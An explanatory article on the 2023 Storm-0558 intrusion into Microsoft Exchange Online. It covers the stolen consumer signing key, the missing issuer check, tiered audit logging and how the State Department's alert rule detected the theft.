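# The Storm-0558 breach: what cloud customers can see when their provider fails

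## Cloud tenants, signing keys and audit logs

In the Storm-0558 breach of May and June 2023, hackers broke into Exchange Online, the email service that Microsoft runs for companies and governments. Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for the group, which has ties to the Chinese state. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 individuals, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to Beijing, R. Nicholas Burns, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge the tokens that give users access to their mail. The State Department's security staff noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, when they saw odd entries in a log of mailbox activity, and they contacted the company on 16 June. The Cyber Safety Review Board (the Board), a panel of US officials and private-sector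 experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

When any cloud company's own systems fail, as Microsoft's did, how much its customers can find out for themselves depends on who does which job in the service, how the service recognises its users, and who keeps the records.

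### Provider and tenant

A cloud provider, such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud, runs computing services for others on its own machines. Each customer organisation is a tenant, with its own separate share of the provider's cloud. The provider and the tenant divide the work of security depending on what the tenant rents. A tenant that rents bare machines looks after the operating system and everything that runs on it. With a platform service, the provider takes over the operating system. With a finished application such as Exchange Online, the provider manages the whole application, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, and the tenant decides who may use it and how to set it up. Microsoft says the customer is always responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access management.

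The tenant answers for its data, but whether a stranger can read the data also depends on systems that only the provider controls. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) described physical security as the one duty that falls wholly on the provider. The Storm-0558 case is hard to reconcile with that, because no customer had any part in guarding the stolen key. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, makes the provider responsible for issuing and signing login tokens. It also acknowledges that government agencies "do not always have the visibility they need" into the outside services they buy.

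A provider failure is a flaw, theft or error inside the provider's systems that the tenant did not cause and cannot repair. In *Microsoft hit by Storm season*, written for the security company Sophos in July 2023, Paul Ducklin pointed out that both weaknesses behind the breach were in Microsoft's back-end operations, so customers had no patch to install. He counted this as good news, which it is for an overworked IT department, but it also means that customers had no faulty software of their own to examine.

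### From login to token

Someone who opens her work email types a password and perhaps confirms the login on her phone. These go to a separate identity system, not to the mail service. The identity system (for organisations using Microsoft, Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory) checks them and gives her browser an access token, a signed statement of who she is and what she may open. The browser sends the token with each later request, and the mail service lets her in based on the token alone. Ducklin compares the login to showing a passport at the check-in desk, and the token to the boarding card that gets the passenger through the rest of the airport.

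The token format that Microsoft documents for developers has three parts. The header gives the type of signature and an identifier for the key that made it. The body holds claims about who issued the token, which tenant and user it concerns, which service it is for, and when it expires. The last part is the signature. To make it, the identity system reduces the header and body to a single number *m* and computes s = mᵈ mod n, where *d* is the private half of the signing key. It publishes the other half, the numbers *n* and *e*, so anyone can check the signature by computing sᵉ mod n and seeing whether the result is *m*. If a forger changes one letter of the body, *m* changes and the old signature no longer matches. No known practical method can work out *d* from the published numbers at the key sizes in use.

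This design is attractive because every mail server in the world can check a token itself, without calling the identity system or needing an up-to-date list of all tokens in circulation.

Microsoft tells developers who build on its platform how a service should check a token. The service finds the published key that matches the identifier in the token's header and uses it to verify the signature. It compares the issuer in the token with the issuer it expects. It confirms that it is the token's intended audience, because a token for a calendar application should not give access to a payroll system. It also checks the expiry time, which by default is between 60 and 90 minutes after issue.

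Microsoft has separate signing keys for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com addresses, and for organisations, but it publishes both in one shared document. Each key is listed with the issuer it may sign for. A service that accepts tokens from many tenants has to compare that issuer with the tenant in the token, or it will accept a valid signature from the wrong key. Exchange Online had a flaw in this check, which let the attackers use a consumer key to open government mailboxes.

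### Why a stolen key defeats the login

These checks establish that someone with the signing key wrote the token, not that anyone logged in. A thief who holds the key can put any user's name in a token, choose an expiry time and sign it, and the mail service will accept it. He never has to enter a password or a code from a phone, because those are checked at login, which he skips. Changing the victim's password doesn't stop him, and short token lifetimes do little to slow him because he can write a new token whenever the old one expires.

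Stealing a token is much less serious than stealing the signing key. Microsoft's tokens were bearer tokens, which worked for whoever presented them, with no further proof of identity. Malware on an official's laptop could therefore copy her token for use elsewhere. Ducklin calls this one of the most likely explanations when a stranger turns up with someone else's token, and Microsoft's investigators began with similar assumptions. But a stolen token gives the attacker one user's access for an hour or so, and the theft leaves traces on a device that the tenant owns and can examine. An attacker with the key can reach every account on every service that trusts it, without touching the tenant's equipment.

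The Cyber Safety Review Board described signing keys as the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect, because the thief's tokens look legitimate.

Several measures can limit the damage from a stolen signing key, but for a service like Exchange Online only the provider can put them in place. The provider can replace its keys often, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft says it does this periodically, and immediately in an emergency, but it guarantees no interval. The provider can also give each customer a separate key, so that one theft exposes only one customer. Finally, it can give up some convenience and stop relying on signatures alone to check tokens. The Board learned that Google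 rebuilt its identity system to record tokens in a database when it issues them, wherever possible. A forged token then fails even if its signature is valid, because Google has no record of issuing it. A tenant can ask about these measures before it signs a contract.

### What an audit log contains, and who decides

If an intruder leaves nothing on the tenant's own machines, the tenant must rely on the audit log, a record of who did what in the service. The provider writes this log because the service runs on its computers, so the provider decides what to record, how much of it the tenant sees, how long to keep it and what to charge. Each of these decisions mattered in the breach.

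A provider can hold logs that its customers cannot see. Microsoft told the US Commerce Department, another victim, that some of Microsoft's information came from logs available only to its internal teams. Commerce asked for those logs, and Microsoft handed over portions. The provider's retention period also limits how precisely anyone can date an intrusion. Microsoft gave 15 May as the start, but the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because the published date reflected a standard 30-day log retention period.

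Price had the plainest effect on what customers could see. Microsoft sold its logging in tiers, and only the premium tier included MailItemsAccessed, the event type that records access to individual mailboxes. The State Department had bought a licence that included it, and few if any other victims had. Once the breach was known, Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for victims who lacked the licence, but this captured activity only from that day forward. Microsoft had never collected the earlier records for Commerce, which had been without the licence. The Board recommended that every access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider, should produce a log that the customer gets free of charge and the provider keeps for at least six months.

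An administrative log records changes to the configuration, such as a new account, a password reset, a wider permission, or a rule that forwards mail to an outside address. A read log records each access to a message or file. Administrators make comparatively few changes in a day, while users in a large organisation open messages constantly, so the read log is far larger and more expensive to store and search.

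Many intruders show up in the administrative log because they need to give themselves rights they lack. An intruder with a forged token is treated as the mailbox's owner, who can already read everything in it, so he has no need to change anything. The theft therefore appears, if at all, in the records of mail being read. HealthITSecurity's *CISA Warns Critical Infrastructure of APT Actors Targeting Outlook Online* quoted the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, as saying they knew of no other audit logs or events that would have detected the activity.

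Evidence of a forged visit is easy to miss even in the logs, because the entry carries the victim's own name. The Board noted that the State Department's alerts concerned activity that could have passed for normal. It also heard that few organisations analysed the log of mailbox reads in any depth, and that smaller ones would struggle to. The log is still worth giving to every tenant, despite the volume of records to store, because it can also be used to reconstruct events afterwards. Catching an intruder in the act takes skilled staff who know what normal traffic looks like. Reconstruction is easier, because by then somebody has usually worked out what to search for, and a tenant can hire help as long as the provider made the records.

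### Six questions after a provider failure

A customer who learns of a provider failure needs to know whether an intruder got in, what they took, when they started, how they got in, whether the intrusion has ended and whether its cause has been fixed. The customer's tenant visibility is measured by how many of these six questions it can answer from evidence it holds itself, without asking the provider. The first three concern the tenant's own data, and a good log of reads can go a long way towards answering them. The other three concern the provider's systems, so the tenant mostly has to take the provider's word. The facts below come from the Board's review.

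1. Was I accessed? A tenant with a log of reads can look. Without one it waits for a notice from the provider. In this intrusion only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

2. What was taken? A log of reads narrows this down to particular messages, though it cannot show which of them the intruder kept. A tenant without the log has little choice but to assume the loss of the whole mailbox. Storm-0558 took an unknown number of emails from British organisations, which did not have the fuller logging.

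3. Since when? The start date determines how much correspondence the tenant must treat as exposed. Microsoft's first reports to Commerce put the theft on 21 June 2023; audit logs that it provided later showed access on 6 June.

4. By what route? The right response depends on it. A stolen password calls for a reset and an infected laptop for a search of the machine, while neither does anything about forged tokens. Microsoft itself did not establish that the tokens were forgeries until about 26 June, ten days after the State Department got in touch.

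5. Is it over? A tenant can watch its log for further suspicious reads, but a quiet log is weak evidence, since the intruder may be waiting or may have another way in. Microsoft relied on an indirect sign. Almost as soon as it had invalidated the stolen key, it saw Storm-0558 trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which suggested that the old way in no longer worked.

6. Is the cause fixed? Here the breach had two causes, and only one has a clear answer. Microsoft repaired the flaw that let a consumer key open the mail of organisations. But when the Board finished its review in March 2024, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key, and it remained an open question whether the group had taken others. Customers had to decide whether to leave their mail with Microsoft without knowing either.

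## How one stolen consumer key opened government mailboxes

The key that Storm-0558 stole should not have worked against the State Department in 2023. Microsoft had meant to retire it two years earlier, and even while in use it was supposed to work only for personal accounts, such as Hotmail. It opened government mailboxes because of a series of decisions and oversights at Microsoft, some of them years old.

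### A key past its retirement date

Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago and added the one for organisations later. In the newer system it automated key rotation, the regular replacement of signing keys. It planned to move the consumer system to the same technology but had not done so when the breach happened. Staff therefore had to replace consumer keys by hand, which they did infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys entirely, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. It had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about ageing keys still in service.

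Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It told the Board that it delayed this because of unforeseen problems hardening the consumer key systems. The key stayed in place for over two more years.

For *Compromised Microsoft Key*, published in July 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz searched the Internet Archive's public copies of Microsoft's old key lists. They found one key that had been listed since at least 2016 and that Microsoft replaced between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Its certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, and its fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had given for the stolen key.

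Microsoft called the key "inactive", which is true in the sense that the identity system had stopped signing new tokens with it. But the public half was still on the list of trusted keys, so a service that looked it up would accept anything signed with the private half. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (14 July 2023) is muddled on this point. It describes the key as inactive and then, in the same paragraph, counts it among the keys that were active before the incident.

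The key list was one of the few parts of the provider's systems that outsiders could see. A customer who checked it in 2022 could have seen a six-year-old key with an expired certificate and fairly complained, but could not have learned from the list that anyone had stolen the key. It is still unknown how the group got it.

### One list for two kinds of key

The shared list of consumer and enterprise keys dates from September 2018, when Microsoft introduced a shared endpoint, a web address where services could fetch both kinds. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), it did this because more and more customers wanted applications that worked with both personal and work accounts.

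Services that used the shared list had to check the issuer, and Microsoft updated its documentation to say so. But few programmers write their own token checks; most call a library, a package of ready-made code. Microsoft's library verified the signature without checking which kind of key had made it. Developers had to read the documentation and add the missing check themselves.

In 2022 Microsoft moved its own mail systems to the shared endpoint. The mail developers assumed that the library did the complete check, so they added no checks of their own. From then on, Exchange Online would accept a consumer key for an organisation's mailbox. Storm-0558 started using this flaw less than a year and a half later.

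Microsoft blames its mail developers for the error. The Board puts more weight on the libraries, which Microsoft "had not adequately updated" for the shared endpoint. It also found that Microsoft used a variety of libraries to check tokens in different systems, which made correct checking harder to enforce and the repair more complicated. The libraries seem the more important fault, because Microsoft's own mail developers were well placed to understand its documentation and still got it wrong. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* (September 2023) concluded that any of Microsoft's customers might have made the same mistake in their own applications.

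Nobody outside the group knows how it found the flaw. Microsoft speculated to the Board that the hackers found it by trial and error while researching Microsoft's technology in test tenants. Wiz suggested that they could instead have read the library's open-source code, noticed that the issuer check was missing, and guessed that somebody had forgotten to add it.

### A forged token, check by check

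To get into a State Department official's mail, the group could write a token containing her name and department and sign it with the 2016 key. It would do this on its own machines, so neither Microsoft nor the State Department could see anything yet. As Wiz pointed out, a customer who later searches the records of issued tokens will not find this one, because Microsoft never issued it.

The group then presents the token to Outlook Web Access, the version of Exchange Online that people use in a browser. The service reads the key's identifier in the token's header and finds it on the shared list. This step would have failed if Microsoft had retired the key on schedule. It was also a good place for an alarm, because the identity system no longer signed anything with this key, so any new token that carried its identifier had to be forged. Once Microsoft's investigators had identified the key,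 they used this fact to pick out the group's activity. The Board thought that an alert for tokens that Microsoft's systems could not have produced would likely have let Microsoft stop or detect the intrusion by itself. The State Department could not see this step, because the token passed from the group's servers to Microsoft's.

The signature check comes next, and the token passes it. The signature is mathematically perfect, so there is nothing here for anyone to notice.

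Then the service should compare the issuer attached to the key with the issuer in the token, but this check was missing. According to the list, the key belonged to the consumer system, while the token concerned an employee of a government department, so a service that made the comparison would have rejected the token. Microsoft had evidence of this mismatch in every such request. In its July analysis, it called the use of the wrong key "an obvious indicator" of the group's activity, because no Microsoft system signs tokens in this way, but only Microsoft could look for that indicator. The remaining checks, on the token's audience and expiry time, gave no protection because the forger had written those entries too.

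Once inside the web mail service, the group needed another token to fetch messages from Exchange Online. Web mail gets these tokens from an internal interface, which issued one to the group. According to Microsoft, the interface also had a design flaw. It would issue a new token to anyone who presented one it had issued earlier, when it should have required a token from one of the two identity systems. The group could therefore renew its access without starting over, using tokens issued by Microsoft's own interface.

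This step left traces at Microsoft. Investigators first thought the tokens had been stolen, but after several days of analysis they saw that the credentials in the mail system did not match any token in the identity system's logs, which eventually turned them toward forgery as the explanation. A customer could hardly have made the same comparison because, the Board found, the logs Microsoft gave customers did not show how the tokens in this intrusion were related.

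Finally, the group read the mail, using scripts that could download messages and attachments, find whole conversations and list the folders in a mailbox. This was the only step that left a trace on the victim's side, an entry in the log of mailbox reads, and only if the victim had paid for that log. An odd location might have revealed the intrusion, but the group sometimes connected through servers near its targets, probably to blend in with ordinary traffic.

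### Who lost mail

The 22 organisations included the State and Commerce Departments, the US House of Representatives and three think tanks. According to the Board, the victims outside the United States included four government bodies, three private organisations and four educational ones. At least 391 of the 503 personal accounts were in the United States, and some were Hotmail accounts of people who worked or had worked for one of the affected government organisations. Other accounts had links to Western Europe, the Asia-Pacific region, Latin America and the Middle East. The group had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks.

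By 19 June, investigators had identified six compromised accounts at the State Department. They then found six others and later one more. If all of the roughly 60,000 stolen emails came from those 13 accounts, the group took an average of about 4,600 from each, so it was copying mail in bulk.

The stolen government mail was unclassified, according to CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023). The mailboxes included those of Daniel Kritenbrink, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, and of staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. Even unclassified correspondence from Blinken's staff would be useful to the government about to host him. The Board judged that some of the officials' mailboxes likely contained information about American diplomatic and economic policy towards China.

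Microsoft's public figures were vaguer than the ones it later gave the Board. In its first post about the breach, on 11 July 2023, Microsoft (2023) reported approximately 25 affected organisations, which is close enough to 22 for an early count. *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, which Microsoft published the same day, mentioned "a small number" of personal accounts. Microsoft had given the FBI a list of affected email accounts the day before, but the Board does not say how long that list was. Microsoft may still have been counting, but few readers would have taken "a small number" to mean 503.

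Even so, these numbers are low for a key that could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets, weighing what it might learn against the risk of being noticed. The Board adds that the group went for valuable and time-sensitive material first. Until the State Department raised the alarm, the number of victims depended mainly on the group's choices.

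### How far the key could reach

In its July post, Microsoft said it had observed the forged tokens only in Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com, its consumer mail service. Ten days later, Wiz published its analysis of which applications would have accepted a token signed with the 2016 key.

Whether an application was vulnerable to the stolen key depended on whose accounts it served and which key list it used. Applications for personal accounts accepted the key by design, including Microsoft's own SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams for personal users, and any other company's application with a "log in with Microsoft" button. If an application took both personal and work accounts, an attacker with the key could pose as a personal user, and could also pose as an employee if the developers had left out the issuer check, as Microsoft's mail team had. Applications for work accounts from many organisations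 were safe unless their developers had mistakenly pointed them at the shared key list. Wiz thought some had, because Microsoft's documentation was unclear. Applications for a single organisation were safe, as were those using an older version of Microsoft's login protocol. Even with these exceptions, Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable.

In response, Microsoft told the trade publication CRN that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild" (CRN, *Microsoft Cloud Breach*). This does not contradict Wiz, which was describing what the key could open rather than what the group had been seen to open. Wiz sells cloud security products and has some interest in large threats, but it thanked Microsoft's staff for helping to make sure that its post was technically accurate. The Board later agreed with Wiz about the key's reach, finding that the group could have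 used it on other Microsoft and third-party applications. Some of these trusted the key on purpose, because they served consumers, and others trusted it because of faulty checks.

It is harder to establish whether the group used the key elsewhere. Microsoft told the Board it was confident that only Exchange Online was affected, based on extensive log analysis and direct tracking of the group. This is good evidence for Microsoft's own services in the spring of 2023, because the wrong key marked each forged request, but it is weaker for earlier periods. Wiz reasoned that the group might have held the key for two years, and asked whether Microsoft's logs went back far enough, and contained the right details, to rule out other uses. Because the flaw in Exchange dates only from 2022, Wiz also wondered whether the hackers had found the same mistake in another application before then. The two-year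 estimate relied on an account of the theft that Microsoft has since corrected, so it is now only one possibility, but the correction did not provide a firm date.

Microsoft's assurance means very little for applications that customers run themselves, because these check tokens on the customer's own server with a copy of the public key and don't need to notify Microsoft. Customers could in principle search their logs for the identifier of the 2016 key, but Wiz found that most applications don't record the token or the key that signed it. Developers whose applications accept only work accounts have a better chance of spotting a forged token, because any token from the consumer system is suspicious there and applications log the issuer more often. Other developers cannot know whether forged tokens were used. In this respect, a company running its own application could be worse off than the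 State Department was with its email, even though the company controlled the application.

### Closing the hole

Only Microsoft could stop the intrusion. CISA and the FBI told organisations that all the remedies were Microsoft's responsibility, and that the general precautions the agencies recommended would not prevent an attack with a stolen consumer key. Microsoft and the Board agree on most of what the company did but give different dates.

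| Date in 2023 | Microsoft | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | No step listed | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key |
| 26 June | Web mail stops renewing the tokens that the internal interface had issued | Microsoft discovers that the group is using tokens signed with the 2016 key |
| 27 June | Web mail stops accepting tokens signed with the 2016 key | Microsoft believes it has identified the technique and clears stored data, so that credentials derived from the key stop working |
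| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key and revokes all the consumer signing keys then valid | No separate date |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the key for affected personal accounts, so that tokens already issued stop working | Last day of the repairs |

The Board says Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, which is hard to accept. That would be two days before Microsoft discovered that anyone was misusing it, and elsewhere the review places the revocation after the discovery. The Board's two references for the date are Microsoft's July analysis, whose list of steps begins on 26 June, and an anonymous source. Wiz found the old key still on the public list in a copy from 27 June, which rules out a replacement on the 24th, though Microsoft could have blocked the key inside its mail service without changing the list. Microsoft's record of the servers that the group used to manage its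 tokens also fits the later dates. It shows one server in use until 25 June, then none until a new one appeared on the 28th.

The difference is only two or three days, but it affects how much mail a victim should treat as exposed. The Board reports that the group accessed six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June, so it seems to have been getting into new mailboxes several days after the department called Microsoft. If Microsoft's dates are right, it could have continued for another two or three days.

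Personal accounts may have stayed open longer than organisations' mail. Microsoft shut the group out of organisations' mail on 27 June but did not block previously issued tokens for the affected consumers until 3 July. The group's last known token server went offline on 4 July. Microsoft does not say whether anyone read personal mail in the six days before the block, but the owners of the 503 accounts have reason to assume someone did.

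Microsoft also moved its consumer signing keys into the store used for enterprise keys, further isolated the key systems from its corporate network and added more automatic alerts. After disabling the 2016 key, it saw the group try and fail to make new tokens. Wiz could check some of this from outside, again by reading the public lists. In September it found at least one key on the shared list that had also been there in October 2022. Microsoft may still have kept its promise, which was to revoke only the consumer keys, because the shared list also includes enterprise keys. Wiz advised replacing that key too, and said companies should ideally change signing keys every few weeks.

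Customers still had to secure their own applications. In mid-July Microsoft released libraries that check the issuer automatically and encouraged customers to install them at their next security maintenance, saying there was "no immediate risk" because the key had been invalidated. Wiz was more worried, because an application that kept its own copy of the key list would go on trusting the stolen key until the copy was refreshed, which Microsoft advises doing at least once a day. And if the group had already used a forged token to get into a customer's application, it could have created a separate access key or left a back door there, and Microsoft's changes would not have removed either.

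## How the State Department detected the intrusion from its own logs

Exchange Online accepted the forged tokens but still recorded the group's mailbox reads in a log called MailItemsAccessed. The State Department had written a rule that searched this log for unusual programs, and on 16 June 2023 the rule led the department's analysts to the intrusion.

### What a MailItemsAccessed event records

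According to CISA and the FBI, Exchange Online generates the MailItemsAccessed event whenever a licensed user accesses items in a mailbox, with any program and over any type of connection. The service checks a token before letting a request in and logs the access later, when it hands over the mail. If a forged token passes the check, the service therefore logs the request like any other. An intruder who skips the login leaves no login record, but reading the mail still creates an access record.

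How much the log shows about a theft depends on how the intruder accessed the mail. According to Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)*, when a program opens individual messages, Exchange Online records the identifier of each one and combines everything opened within two minutes into a single entry with a count. Investigators can use the identifiers to list the messages that the intruder opened. If the program instead synchronises a folder, copying its contents to another machine, Microsoft advises investigators to assume that the intruder has everything in it.

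The log can also have gaps, because Exchange Online stops recording reads of a mailbox for 24 hours if the mailbox produces more than 1,000 of these entries in less than 24 hours. *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025), a guide from the security company NVISO, recommends checking for such a pause first, because an investigator who finds one has to assume that the intruder took the whole mailbox. An intruder who triggers the pause has already left 1,000 entries, so the pause mainly makes it harder to work out what was taken. But if the owner's own activity triggers it, an intruder could read the mailbox for a day without leaving any entries. The Board does not mention whether any State Department mailbox reached the limit.

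CISA tested whether the group could have avoided the log. Without the stolen key, CISA could not forge tokens, so it generated similar ones in web mail and used them to imitate the group's requests to download mail. Investigators later examined the group's tools and confirmed that the imitation was accurate apart from the forging. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided producing MailItemsAccessed entries, and that CISA could detect similar activity in future if it had the relevant logs.

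The test supports that conclusion well for this technique, because the forging happens before the part that CISA imitated. The conclusion doesn't extend to other data in the cloud. The Board found that cloud providers offer no comparable log for some kinds of critical business data, so a customer might find no trace of a thief who used a forged token to reach it. When CISA contacted Microsoft about its work, the company confirmed that it had seen the imitation in a test tenant.

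### Big Yellow Taxi

MailItemsAccessed entries do not mark reads as suspicious, so the State Department's security operations centre, the team that monitors its systems for attacks, had to find a way to distinguish an intruder's reads from those of staff. It used the AppID, which identifies the application that made the request.

This was a sensible choice. Diplomats read mail at odd hours and from all over the world, so the time and place of a read are weak evidence of who is reading. The programs they use change much less. An organisation's mail typically passes through versions of Outlook and perhaps some tools for backup or legal searches, and new programs are added infrequently.

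The centre called its rule "Big Yellow Taxi". The Board describes how the rule worked but does not print it. The centre first used the log to list every application that opened mailboxes in the department. The rule then compared each new log entry with this baseline and raised an alert if the application was not on it. The alert included the application's identifier and details, along with some context about the mailbox, and the analyst had to work out whether there was an innocent explanation.

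If *B* is the set of AppIDs that normally open mailboxes in the tenant, the rule for a log entry *e* is:

alert(*e*) if and only if type(*e*) = MailItemsAccessed and AppID(*e*) ∉ *B*

The symbol ∉ means "is not a member of". The condition does not depend on passwords, tokens or keys, so it can detect an intruder who uses an unforeseen method, if they read mail with an unfamiliar application.

CISA and the FBI report that the State Department saw entries in its logs with an unexpected AppID, from an application that did not normally access the department's mail. They do not name the application.

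The State Department also had a rule that compared each application's activity in Exchange Online with its usual pattern. The Board does not give the rule's thresholds. The simplest version would raise an alert when an application opened more mailboxes in a day than its normal upper limit. Such a rule could catch some intruders who use an application already on the list.

The main rule cannot catch intruders whose requests carry the AppID of an application that the department's staff use every day. CISA showed that Storm-0558 could not avoid producing a log entry, but not that it could not avoid an unusual AppID. The security software company Elastic published its own version of the rule on 18 July 2023, six days after the government's advisory. *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client* (2023) warns that attackers with compromised tokens also abuse Microsoft's own applications to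 read mail without raising suspicion. It is unclear why Storm-0558 did not use a familiar AppID, though it may not have known that anyone was checking.

The list also needs care when an organisation first draws it up, because if an intruder is already reading mail, the intruder's application will be counted as normal. The State Department had an advantage here because it had been dealing with anomalous access to mailboxes for three years.

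An earlier version of Elastic's rule listed known application identifiers and raised an alert on any other. Elastic advised users that an alert was probably a false positive if the application opened a very large number of mailboxes. That is reasonable for an ordinary company, where the most likely cause is a new tool the IT department has installed for everyone. It would have been bad advice if a thief had used the 2016 key on every mailbox in the organisation. Storm-0558 picked a handful of people at the State Department, so its activity would have looked more suspicious on this test.

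### Why most alerts are harmless

The State Department had seen false alarms from Big Yellow Taxi before, which is expected even from a good rule because intrusions are so rare.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose an organisation has 20,000 mailboxes and the rule raises 10 harmless alerts a day. This is an accurate rule, since on an average day it wrongly flags only one mailbox in 2,000. Suppose also that there is one intrusion a year, which touches 6 mailboxes and raises one alert for each. Over a year the analysts receive 3,650 harmless alerts and 6 true ones, so the share of true alerts is

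6 / (3,650 + 6) ≈ 0.16%

or about one in 609. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right more than 99.8% of the time and would miss every intrusion.

Refining the rule helps only up to a point. For one alert in ten to be true, the organisation would have to cut false alerts from 3,650 a year to 54, or about one a week. The easiest way to do that is to add more applications to the list of normal ones, but each addition gives an intruder another identifier to use unnoticed.

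The organisation therefore has to investigate alerts that are almost certainly harmless, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a missed intrusion would do. At a quarter of an hour each, the alerts in the example would take about 914 hours a year, roughly half of one analyst's working time. A foreign ministry protecting its minister's correspondence with Beijing should be willing to spend that time, but a small firm may reasonably decide otherwise.

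A quick look at whose mailboxes triggered the alerts can also change the odds a great deal. Suppose that 100 of the 20,000 mailboxes belong to staff who are preparing the minister's next trip. If harmless alerts were random, the chance of two both landing in this group would be 1 in 40,000. In practice they aren't random, and the trip's staff might have started using a new scheduling tool that morning, but a phone call can rule that out.

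According to the Board, the State Department's analysts had a limited view of what the intruder was doing, but they quickly saw that the affected people were supporting Blinken's trip to Beijing. This greatly helped them refine their analysis.

The Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US federal employees, honoured Gharun Lacy, who led the State Department's team. Its account quotes Chris DeRusha, the former federal chief information security officer, who also sat on the Board. He remembered the first sign as "a relatively common anomaly" and praised Lacy's judgment in acting on it. An awards page is bound to be generous, but his description fits the department's rating of the alert as only a moderate-level event. The department still called Microsoft the same day.

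### From 15 to 19 June

The Board gives two dates for the detection. According to its overview, the department's security centre noticed anomalies in access to the department's mail systems on Thursday 15 June and saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts the next day. According to the Board's later account, the department first detected the intrusion on 16 June, when an analyst saw the alerts. Both dates can be right if the centre noticed something odd on Thursday and had a definite reason to investigate on Friday.

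The analysts then worked through a holiday weekend with Microsoft's support. The National Security Agency and CISA joined them, and by Monday 19 June the department had confirmed the intrusion.

| Date in June 2023 | Event | State Department accounts known to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Earliest access that the department later reported to the FBI | None |
| 15 June | Security centre notices anomalies in access to mail | None |
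| 16 June | Big Yellow Taxi alerts; the department contacts Microsoft | Not yet established |
| 19 June | The department confirms the intrusion | 6 |
| 21–24 June | The department learns of further accounts | 12 |
| Later | Investigators examine a server that the group had used | 13 |

The Board's wording does not make clear whether 21 to 24 June is when the group got into the second set of six accounts or when the department found them. These accounts therefore do not prove that the intrusion was still spreading after the department called Microsoft.

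According to the State Department's dates, it caught the group about three days after the first known access to the department's mail, which is very fast for espionage. But the campaign had already been under way for about a month, and the department's rule could protect other victims only after the group had attacked the department itself.

Ambassador Gentry Smith, who headed the department's Diplomatic Security Service, said that without the discovery the attack "could have gone undetected for a much longer period of time". This seems right, since Microsoft had not noticed anything by then. Lacy's team found the intrusion, but only Microsoft could block the key, so Service to America Medals overstates the team's role when it credits them with shutting the attack down in ten days.

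Investigators did not find the thirteenth account by searching the department's records, which raises doubt about whether the log was complete. On 21 June the US government used legal process to obtain a copy of the disk of a rented server that the group had been using, and the State Department later learned of the account by analysing the server. The Board does not explain why the log had not revealed the account. Recording may have paused, the AppID may have looked normal, or the analysts may not have reached that account yet.

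### Did the premium licence catch the breach?

The State Department had Microsoft's G5 licence, the top tier for government customers. The licence included Purview Audit (Premium), which supplied the MailItemsAccessed log events. Many people concluded from the case that premium logging had caught the breach.

The strongest evidence that the State Department needed the premium licence to detect the intrusion is a statement by CISA and the FBI that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the group. They published it on 12 July 2023, less than a month after the discovery, and it reflects only what they knew at the time. Microsoft, which knew what other records the department could see, contributed to it. The main reason for doubt is that the Board does not say which records contained the anomalies of 15 June. If the security centre noticed them in other records, the premium log mattered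 less than the agencies thought. They more likely came from the premium log, since the agencies attribute the department's suspicions to MailItemsAccessed entries.

The department probably could not have detected the intrusion without the licence, but buying it was not enough. The Board says this outright. Few organisations studied the log closely, and a customer that paid for it but never searched it would have had a full record of the theft and still learned of it from Microsoft, as other victims did.

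Lacy's team at the State Department had also spent years working on this problem and building its own alerts based on past incidents. When the agencies advised other organisations on how to catch similar intrusions, they recommended the premium log, which comes with the licence. They also told them to learn what normal traffic looks like in their own systems and to put the logs where their security staff can search them, which the licence doesn't cover.

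The department was also somewhat lucky. CISA staff were already there hunting for intruders, under a routine arrangement the department had requested, and they began collecting data for analysis when the alarm came. The group also happened to use an application that stood out.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the department had not adequately secured the IT infrastructure behind its incident response. The department still had to replace 23,689 hardware systems, as well as 3,102 installations of network and server operating system software that had passed their end of life, in some cases more than 13 years earlier. It detected the intrusion despite these weaknesses, which is mildly encouraging for other tenants, who might manage one well-chosen alert long before they can fix everything else.

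The Board says the log has also enabled the detection of other state-backed intrusions into Exchange Online. Microsoft has since made the log more widely available. Tony Redmond (2023) wrote in *Enable the MailItemsAccessed Event for Exchange Online Mailboxes* that customers on the cheaper E3 licence could capture the event without the premium product, though they might have to adjust their settings first.

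### The log showed the effect, not the cause

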